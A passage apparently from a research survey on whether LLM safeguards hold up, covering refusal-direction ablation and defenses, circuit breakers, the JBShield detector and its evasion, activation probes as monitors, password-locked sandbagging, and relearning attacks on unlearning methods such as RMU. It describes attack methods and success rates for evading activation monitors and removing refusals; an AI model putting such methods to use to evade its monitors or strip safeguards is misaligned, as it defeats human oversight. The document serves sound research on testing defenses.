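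Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The categories included harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human. Each category had its own direction. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

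Still, adding almost any of the eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made a model stress that it was not human, and another made it say that it did not understand.

By contrast, removing the direction for general safety refusals made the models answer only 2% to 14% of a pooled set of requests they had refused, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories made them answer 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core and add parts of their own. They averaged over only 32 instructions to compute each direction, a quarter of the number Arditi and colleagues used, so poor estimates may explain some of the failures.

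One well-chosen direction can control most refusals in these models, even though refusal has a more complicated structure inside the network. That structure matters to an attacker only when a single direction is not enough.

### Newer models

Young tested whether newer models resist the attack better, using 972 harmful requests and an automatic judge. The study compared plain direction removal with three other ways of editing the weights. Two of these also use refusal directions, while the third adjusts the weights directly so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. Each method had the same budget and had to keep the model's responses to harmless requests close to the original model's. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model still refused, for older and newer releases from four developers.

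| Model | No edit | Plain direction removal | Most effective of the four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |

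Plain removal of the refusal direction failed completely on Gemma-4-31B, but another edit removed nearly all of the model's refusals. A designer who tried only the 2024 attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust, as designers of image defenses did when they reused old attacks. Edited versions published by others did even better on some models, leaving 1.4% of refusals on Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% on Olmo-3.1-32B.

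Young concludes that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder. With one main run for each model and method, many of the differences between older and newer releases could be due to chance. Some of the resistance is also unrelated to safety training. Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, which restores part of the removed direction. Correcting one method for this reduced refusal in Gemma-4-31B by another 19.9 points, but the model also lost 21.4 points on tests of general ability.

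### Defenses against ablation

Several teams have tried to train models that still refuse after the refusal direction is ablated. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed the direction during training so that the model learned to refuse without it. According to Young, this cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models to explain their refusals at length instead of using a stock phrase. Ablation then reduced refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for the original models.

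Other defenses disguise the direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later layers to read them correctly. Refusal after ablation rose by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B. It rose by 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B, but the model became less useful and its rate of harmful output hardly changed. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) plants a strong false signal so that the attacker removes it and leaves refusal intact. These defenses resemble obfuscated gradients because they interfere with the attacker's measurement but leave in place the mechanism the attacker wants to remove.

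In the broadest comparison, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (*INSEP*, 2026) retrained six earlier defenses on eight models and ran five attacks on each. Their overall score combined resistance to attack with the quality of ordinary answers, because a model that produces gibberish would otherwise count as safe. Every earlier defense scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models, and the method of Yu and colleagues did so on five.

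The team's own defense, INSEP, trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless instructions overlap along the refusal direction, while keeping its refusals and ordinary answers the same. An attacker then learns little from the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of instruction. Results on Qwen2.5-7B show the trade-offs. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the model complied more with harmful requests.

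| Defense | Harm after direction removal | Harm after an automated search for the best edit | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Adversarial training (Yu and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Refusal aliases (Truong) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% |

The comparison may understate how well the earlier defenses work. Brugere and colleagues ran them with their published default settings, and tuning improved most of those they tuned, in one case by 0.32 on the overall score. One of the five attacks was also of a type that only INSEP's training included.

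INSEP has not yet been tested against a fully adaptive attack either. The attackers mostly estimated the refusal direction from instructions that overlapped with INSEP's training data, and none of them searched for a new direction by optimizing it on the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues had published a gradient search of this kind more than a year earlier. It does not depend on the difference between averages, which INSEP makes uninformative, so it is the obvious next test.

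## Do defenses built on a model's internal activations hold up?

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place, so some researchers have tried to target the activations that produce harmful text. An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but if every successful wording puts the network into one of a few internal states, a defender could focus on those states instead of the wording.

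Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a defense called circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argued that the internal state behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that caused it, so a defender only needs to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. They added that a language model writes its answer piece by piece, so an attacker has to keep control through the whole answer, while a defense can interrupt it at any step.

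Anyone who chooses a network's input has some control over its activations, because the network computes them from that input. This casts doubt on two assumptions behind activation-based defenses: that harmful answers come from internal states the defender has seen, and that attackers cannot get the same answers through other states. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated detectors that used the internal representations of image classifiers.

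### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues make two copies of a finished chat model. They freeze one and add a small set of trainable weights to the other. They then run both copies on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

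A model that is good at refusing harmful requests rarely enters the states the defense is meant to guard. For such models, the researchers removed the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers, so the activations would resemble those of a model already complying.

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text *x_s*:

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{frozen}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{trained}}(x_s))\big)$$

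*h* stands for a copy's activations at chosen layers, and cos is their cosine similarity. Suppose the frozen copy's activations are (3, 4). If the trained copy has the same activations, the similarity and the loss are both 1. If training turns the trained copy's activations to (4, −3), at right angles to the frozen copy's, the loss is 0. Turning them further would make the similarity negative, but the loss would stay at 0, so further training could not reduce it.

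The retain loss applies to ordinary text *x_r* and penalizes any change in the activations:

$$L_r = \lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) - h_{\text{trained}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

At step *t* of *T*, training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

The constant α sets the overall strength. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. It took 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When the finished model begins to produce harmful text, its activations leave their usual path, and it writes incoherent text or refuses.

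Zou and colleagues did not train circuit breakers against any particular attack, although Nasr and colleagues group the method with defenses trained on attacks. The harmful training examples were mostly plain requests and answers written by another language model, and Zou and colleagues expected the defense to work against unseen attacks.

### The original results

The first tests supported that expectation. The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without circuit breakers.

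| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient-guided search for added text | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Rewording by another language model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Starting the answer on the model's behalf | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering the activations away from refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
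| Changing the input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks. On MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53. An adversarially trained version scored 6.00 and still complied 31.7% of the time on average.

The defense made Llama 3 refuse more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on harmless requests from real users, and from 4% to 38.5% when outside testers used harmless requests chosen to sound suspicious.

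Zou and colleagues also trained separate models, each on a single category of harm. Each model was best protected against harms close to its own category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on broad ones. The defense does need examples of roughly the right kind of harm, though it may work without advance knowledge of the attack.

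### A stronger attack on the embeddings

A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who has the model's weights can adjust these numbers directly by gradient descent, and the result need not correspond to any real text. Zou and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistically strong but included the attack as a stand-in for the worst case, and they reported success rates of only 15.7% and 9.6%.

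Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test in 2024. They needed only three changes to the attack to succeed every time on both released models, as Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield*. A better optimizer and a better starting point raised the success rates on the two models to 57.2% and 51.7%. Judging several outputs per attack instead of one raised both rates to 100%.

The rise to 57.2% and 51.7% mainly shows that the original test was weak. The attacker had the same access as before and still got one output per attack, so the original search had missed many inputs that worked. Designers of image defenses had made the same mistake by stopping their attacks too early.

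Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, however. Circuit breakers can make a model produce garbled text that an automatic judge mistakes for a harmful answer, and Zou and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts by hand. Another researcher reran the embedding attack without this check and measured a success rate of about 50% on the Llama model.

The last step, to 100%, also changed the definition of success to at least one harmful output among several, so the result is not directly comparable with the original 9.6%. If each output independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 67% of the time. The new definition is fair for an attacker who has the weights and can generate as many outputs as they like. It does expose a weak defense, because such an attacker eventually gets a harmful answer to every request.

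The attack also succeeded on undefended models 100% of the time under this measure. Circuit breakers therefore gave no measurable protection against this attacker, but a test that every model fails can't show whether some are harder to break than others. The results for single outputs suggest that some protection remained, since even the original, weaker attack had succeeded 92.1% and 80.4% of the time on the undefended models. Because the attack requires access to the model's weights, these results don't show how well circuit breakers work against someone who can only send prompts.

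### Attacks in ordinary text

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used the model's weights to search for an attack but restricted the result to real text. Most automated searches of this kind try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. A model can begin that way and then continue harmlessly, so that goal is an inconsistent loss, like those Tramèr and colleagues had found in tests of image defenses. Geisler and colleagues instead had a second model judge the answers the target actually wrote, and searched for text that made harmful answers more likely.

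On 200 harmful requests, the new objective raised the attack's success rate from 35% to 73% against ordinary Llama 3 8B, and from 2% to 23% against the version with circuit breakers. The paper's abstract gives 50% for circuit breakers, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had already broken the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful answers that model gave. On all 200 requests, circuit breakers still cut the success rate by about two thirds. They also often made the model stutter late in its answers, so some of the successes may be of little use to an attacker.

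The reinforcement-learning attacker built by Nasr and colleagues had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers. It needed neither the target's embeddings nor its gradients, so circuit breakers can fail even when an attacker has no access to either.

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations in which the user sends a single message. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that human attackers could also jailbreak models with circuit breakers and similar defenses by spreading the attack over several messages. This does not refute the original claims, but most people send chatbots more than one message in a conversation.

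Circuit breakers do better against attacks that apply the same change to every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested models trained to hide an ability by answering questions badly unless the input contained a password. One fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After the researchers added circuit breaking, the same edit recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. With the password, the model still scored almost as well as the original, so circuit breaking had blocked the ability without deleting it. These results cover only the fixed edits tested, and the paper notes that attacks optimized for each input do break circuit breakers.

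### How JBShield failed

Circuit breakers retrain the model, whereas *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and checks the activations for each prompt. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues argued that a model recognizes the harm in a jailbreak much as it does in a plain harmful request, through a signal they called the toxic concept, but that the jailbreak also activates a second signal, the jailbreak concept, which pushes the model to comply.

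For each type of jailbreak, JBShield used 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks to find two directions in the model's activation space, one for a toxic concept and one for a jailbreak concept. It scores how closely a new prompt matches each direction and flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It can then strengthen the toxic concept and weaken the jailbreak concept in the activations, so that the model gives a safe answer.

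Zhang and colleagues reported that the average success rate fell from 61% to 2% across five models and nine attacks. They also ran three adaptive attacks, which never succeeded on Llama 3 8B and succeeded at most 18% of the time on the other models. But Derya and Sunar point out that the paper does not give the exact loss for the adaptive attacks, and say they could not find public code for them.

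Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield on Llama 3 8B with full access to the model and the defense. JBShield flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score are both high, so an attacker can escape detection by lowering either one. Their first attack only suppressed the refusal direction. JBShield caught nearly all of the resulting prompts, and the attack succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. They then added a term that lowered the toxic score, and the success rate rose to 53.4% in the best setting. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for all of these prompts, but JBShield didn't flag them because the toxic score was low.

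These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. In its best setting, the combined attack produced 88 candidates for 100 requests, and 53.4% of them, or 47, succeeded. A simpler attack that only lowered the toxic score produced 94 candidates, and 50% of them, also 47, succeeded. The combined attack therefore shows no clear advantage over lowering the toxic score alone.

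When JBShield also adjusted the activations, the combined attack's success rate fell to 30.7%, or 27 of the 100 requests. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind and repeated the attack on each version. The attack succeeded against the detector 43.6% to 64.1% of the time, so a poor choice of examples does not explain the detector's failure.

### How Derya and Sunar rebuilt it

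The attack left traces in other parts of the network. At the layer it targeted, the attack's prompts had an alignment with the refusal direction close to zero, between the typical values for harmless and harmful prompts. By the last layer, their alignment had shifted toward that of harmful prompts. The alignment of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful, varied less from layer to layer.

Derya and Sunar built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, on this difference. It measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and at the last five positions in the prompt. This gives 15 numbers, which they call a fingerprint. The detector then computes how far the fingerprint *f* lies from the average fingerprint μ of a group of known prompts:

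$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how fingerprints vary within the group. With only one number, *d* would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. If harmless prompts averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 0.05 would give a *d* of 2.5. With 15 numbers, the formula also accounts for those that tend to rise and fall together.

The detector computes a new prompt's distance *d* from harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is too large. It lets plain harmful requests through because the model normally refuses those by itself. Unlike JBShield, it needs no examples of jailbreaks and doesn't require two conditions to hold at once, which would let an attacker evade it by breaking either one.

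With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133. This was the easy test, because the prompts had inspired the detector's design and had not been optimized against it.

Derya and Sunar then wrote two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the detector. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacks could usually make the model comply, but rarely without triggering the detector. Derya and Sunar believe that these two goals conflict, because suppressing refusal moves the activations away from those of harmless prompts.

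Their evidence for this is still limited. They tested one model with 100 requests per attack, and many of the searches used most of their 600-step budget. They did not test an attacker who can change the embeddings. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the most resistant detector of 2017 also failed, before they found a better loss function.

The new detector also misses many jailbreaks that weren't adapted to evade it. It caught only 58% of jailbreaks reworded by another language model and 72% of those from another automated method, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield. Fluent rewording produces activations close to those of harmless prompts, which makes these jailbreaks hard to detect by looking for unusual activations.

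### Probes as monitors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It takes little extra computation because the model produces those activations anyway. Zou and colleagues tried probes as an alternative to circuit breakers, stopping the answer whenever a probe flagged it. On Llama 3 8B, the attacks' average success rate over five tests fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the simplest probe and to 6.8% with a slightly larger one. With circuit breakers, it was 3.1%. They cautioned that the attackers did not know about the probes or optimize against them.

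*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that companies now use probes to monitor for misuse in production. In its experiments with 768 trained probes, verdicts on a fixed prompt remained stable when the model ran with a different batch size or numerical precision. These experiments tested reliability under ordinary conditions, but researchers have also deliberately evaded activation monitors.

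Anthropic combines probes with other safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with the output of a separate language model trained to recognize harmful exchanges. Because the first probe only sends exchanges to the second stage, it can be oversensitive without causing many refusals. On real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, far below the 1% or 5% at which Derya and Sunar tested their detector.

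Red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system, spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this one. None found an attack that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is stronger evidence than a fixed list of jailbreaks can provide, but the red-teamers were attacking the combined system and could not download the model's weights. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes alone on a fixed set of jailbreaks and report that they were about as robust as a small separate classifier.

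## Does unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Refusal training, circuit breakers and probes leave dangerous knowledge in a model and try to prevent its use. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a trained model. If it succeeds, a jailbreak can't recover the knowledge, and the weights are safer to publish. But a model that fails questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it, and an ordinary test gives the same low score in both cases. A successful attack can show that the knowledge was still there by bringing it back.

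### Two meanings of unlearning

The exact meaning comes from privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may have memorized data about someone who uses that right. The developer could delete the data and train the model again from the beginning, but this costs too much for a large language model. Unlearning tries to get close to the same result by adjusting the finished model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these methods, state the aim as

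$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in P} D(p,\, p_{\text{ideal}})$$

Here *p_ideal* is the probability distribution over answers from a model trained without the data, *D* measures how far another model's distribution is from it, and *P* is the set of results the unlearning method could produce. The method should find the result in *P* closest to *p_ideal*. A model that met this standard could still answer some questions about the missing material by working them out from other things it had read. It would guess at the rest in normal sentences.

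Safety researchers usually want only to stop anyone from getting hazardous knowledge out of the model, whether or not the model resembles a retrained one. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it, and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. A legal duty to erase data may require removal, while suppression may be enough to keep harmful answers from users.

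Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal that needs no retrained model for comparison. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the developers had trained the same model on that date and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really deletes the fact, the final weights should give no clue as to which date was the true one. In symbols,

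$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where θ stands for the trained weights, *U* for the unlearning procedure and *Y* for the right answer. *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only works for facts that a model can't guess from general knowledge.

Researchers can't compute this quantity for a large model, so they attack the model to test whether the knowledge was removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as a failure if an attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data with little or no information about the answers.

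### RMU and the WMDP test

Many of these attacks have targeted RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Its designers published it in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU needs a forget set, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and a retain set of material that the model should keep, such as general biology. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe its two losses, which add up to

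$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

*h* is the model's activations at one chosen layer during training, and *h*₀ is the original model's activations at that layer. The direction *u* is random and fixed before training. The constant *c* sets how far along *u* the activations should go.

On text from the forget set, *x_f*, training pulls the activations toward a single meaningless point, whatever the text says. On text from the retain set, *x_r*, it penalizes any change to them, much as circuit breakers do, with a weight of α. When a hazardous topic comes up, the trained model's later layers receive noise and it writes gibberish. A model that had never been trained on the topic would not behave like this, so RMU is not unlearning in the strict sense. Ren and colleagues class it as a suppression method.

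WMDP has 1,273 questions on dangerous biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each offers four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

### How Łucki and colleagues recovered the answers

Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B (a small open-weight chat model) that RMU's designers had released. For comparison, they trained two more versions of the model. They trained one with NPO (negative preference optimization), an unlearning method that makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. They trained the other to refuse questions about the hazardous topics, using DPO (direct preference optimization), a common form of safety training.

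They took the option with the highest probability as each model's answer, so refusals could not mask its knowledge. The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the three altered versions before and after each attack.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the model's middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
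| Adding optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one activation direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Without an attack, refusal training lowered the WMDP score as much as either unlearning method did. Refusal training isn't meant to delete knowledge, so a low score can't show that a model has lost any.

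RMU had cost the model 34.5 points, and fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set brought back 31.7 of them:

$$\frac{61.6 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{31.7}{34.5} \approx 92\%$$

The same calculation gives 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO, so this attack undid RMU more completely than ordinary refusal training. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. NPO held up best overall, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%.

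Łucki and colleagues removed directions from the unlearned model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done against refusal, but found the directions differently. They gave the original and unlearned models the same hazardous questions and took the difference between their average activations at each layer. Removing these directions restored all the accuracy RMU had taken away. The extra 0.3 points over the original model amount to about four questions and could easily be chance. One direction per layer is far too little to hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so the unlearned model must still have had them.

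The attack that reads answers from the middle layers would have suggested that RMU deletes the knowledge. In the original model, it could pick out correct answers from layer 19 on, but after RMU it did little better than guessing at any layer. RMU removes the knowledge from the activations, but the weights that produce it remain, and they work again once the noise is gone.

RMU's designers had also reported that an automated search for adversarial text failed against their method. Łucki and colleagues found that the noise in the activations disrupts the usual form of this search, much as masked gradients disrupt an attack on an image classifier. They adapted the search to RMU, ran it on six questions, and found text that raised accuracy on the whole biology test to 53.9%. That figure may overstate what an attacker gains, because some of the best texts left the model unable to hold a conversation,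 and with others its answers were fluent but often wrong and too confident.

The white-box attacks refute the idea that RMU removes the knowledge from the weights. They don't refute the weaker claim made by RMU's designers, who assumed an attacker with only black-box access and had themselves reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set restores the knowledge.

Doshi and Stickland tested RMU with prompts alone. They gave the same Zephyr model the biology questions in many forms, including translations, rewordings, and versions with worked examples from other subjects. At best, its accuracy doubled from 14.6% to 29.3%, but it had started below the guessing rate because it often gave no answer. When it did answer, its accuracy fell from 39.1% with the original wording to 32.1% with the new wording. The new wording mostly got the model to answer more often and recovered little knowledge.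 Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people jailbroke an RMU model by hand, so RMU's protection against users who only send text is also incomplete.

### Why relearning can be evidence

A relearning attack is brief further training that brings back supposedly unlearned knowledge. If that training includes the answers being tested, the model could have learned them from the new data, so its correct answers don't show what it knew before. The attack is evidence that knowledge survived unlearning only if the training data do not contain the answers or help anyone work them out.

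Łucki and colleagues met this condition by using very few examples, or examples from outside the forget set. Doshi and Stickland used general web text. After training on it, the RMU model answered 65.7% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for the original model. Ten examples or a sample of ordinary web pages could hardly teach a model over a thousand specialized facts. Still, the data might contain a few useful hints, and using so little of it also limits how strong the attack can be.

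Deeb and Roger designed their test to remove this doubt. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They made a model unlearn all of them, then split them into a training part *T* and a test part *V*. The attacker trains the unlearned model on *T* and tests it on *V*. Because *T* contains no clues to the facts in *V*, the model must still have had those facts if its accuracy on *V* rises. Training on *T* seems to undo a general tendency to withhold the whole group of facts.

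Their main model was Llama 3 8B. Each test part had 157 questions, and the matching training part had 628. They used four sets of facts:

- events of the 20th century and their years;
- exam questions from MMLU, grouped so that the subjects in *T* and *V* had little in common;
- 785 WMDP questions, left over after they removed any that relied on similar facts;
- random birthdays for invented people, which they had to teach the model first.

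They tested RMU, gradient difference, and training the model on false answers. Gradient difference trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They wrote the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for the attack, because a method should remove a fact in every form.

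On the three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training, the attack restored accuracy to near its old level against all three methods. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the dates. They also ran the attack on the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues had attacked, and again recovered most of the lost accuracy.

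The birthday experiments show that the test distinguishes hidden facts from absent ones. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on *T*. Its accuracy on *V* never rose above 31.2%, not far from guessing. They also built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden, by teaching the birthdays to the first half of its layers, then freezing that half and running unlearning only on the second. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on *T* raised it to 83%.

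On the birthdays, the attack recovered very little after unlearning by gradient difference or by training on false answers, though RMU still failed. Facts that a model learned in a short extra round of training may be easier to erase. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts of this kind, and Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

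An early draft of Deeb and Roger's paper had reported the opposite. The attack seemed to recover the facts, but some invented names appeared twice in the data with different birthdays. A reviewer asked about duplicates, and when the researchers replaced them, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

If the attack fails, the facts may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering some would not uncover the others. Their test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

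### Two percentages that measure different things

Deeb and Roger summarize their main result with the figure 88%, which looks much like the 92% calculated above from the results of Łucki and colleagues. The two figures measure different things. The 92% is a share of what the model had lost. Deeb and Roger instead divide one accuracy by another:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

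The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the facts from original training. Both models get the same extra training, so any gain from practicing the question format cancels out. But the rate does not subtract correct guesses, so a model that knows nothing still scores well above zero. If, after training on *T*, the original model gets 65% and the unlearned one 57.2%, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves the unlearned model with 32.2 of the original's 40 points, or about 80%.

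The two measures can differ widely. Before any attack, the RMU model had by definition recovered 0% of its lost accuracy, but its recovery rate was already about 46% (29.9 divided by 64.4). After fine-tuning on ten examples, the figures were 92% and 96%. These recovery rates are approximate because Łucki and colleagues did not retrain the original model. On the birthdays, a recovery rate under 35% means that almost nothing came back, since guessing alone would give at least 25%.

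### When prompting fails and retraining works

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found a case where it would be wrong to conclude that knowledge has probably gone because many kinds of attack fail to recover it. They applied 100 removal requests in a row to the model Yi-6B, using gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text. That text was research abstracts and computer code. They then tried several ways of getting it back.

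| State of the model | Accuracy on the unwanted text |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.90% |
| After 100 removal requests | 0.00% |
| With its weights stored at lower precision | 0.00% |
| With five examples of the text in the prompt | 0.01% |
| With reworded inputs | 0.03% |
| With a known jailbreak | 0.03% |
| After retraining | 78.21% |

Earlier researchers had found that quantization, a routine way to save memory by storing weights at lower precision, can accidentally bring back unlearned material. Here, neither quantization nor any change to the prompt recovered anything, but retraining recovered nearly everything.

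The best retraining result came from training on the unwanted text itself, so it does not meet the condition that the data must leave out the answers. When Xu and colleagues instead used an equal amount of retained text from the same fields, accuracy recovered to 75.86%, and with unrelated text it recovered to 65.66%. The difference was much larger with a tenth as much text. The unwanted text still restored accuracy to 67.28%, while retained or unrelated text had almost no effect.

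Even the result with unrelated text is hard to interpret, because the removal requests had damaged the whole model. In a similar run with slightly gentler settings, accuracy on text the model was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model in that state fails at almost everything, so it is unsurprising that rewording a question did not help. Some of the recovered accuracy may also reflect general language ability rather than memory of the unwanted text. The experiment still shows that failing to recover text through prompting or quantization is poor evidence that the text was deleted.

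Xu and colleagues sort unlearning results by whether the model lost other abilities too and whether retraining restores what it forgot. A single removal request usually did little other damage, and retraining restored the removed material. A hundred requests at moderate settings severely damaged the model, but retraining repaired it. A hundred requests at aggressive settings did permanent damage. Even after retraining on the unwanted text, the model's accuracy was only 2.1% on that text and 1.8% on retained text. None of these three results is what developers want, which is for the model to permanently lose the unwanted material and keep everything else.

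Xu and colleagues came closest to deleting knowledge with WAGLE, a method from another group that changes only the weights that matter most for the unwanted material. Accuracy on the unwanted text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%, recovering about 7% of the loss. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible" and got similar results on two other models.

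The test was easier for the unlearning method to pass than it sounds, because the attacker had none of the unwanted text. In the team's main experiments, a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on retained text also fell by 14.1 points, a large drop for a method that is supposed to leave other knowledge intact.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict whether retraining would repair a model before trying it. A few directions, the largest principal components, usually account for most of the variation in a layer's activations. Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved the average activation along the two largest. In Yi-6B, the average shift was about 12 in a run that retraining could repair and 133 in one that it could not, although accuracy on the unwanted text was below 10% in both.

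However, the measure gives no fixed threshold between reversible and permanent shifts. A shift of 32 was reversible in Yi-6B, while a shift of 34 was permanent in a version of Llama 3 8B. A developer would still have to run the retraining attack on each model to calibrate the measure.

### Unlearning in the minor components

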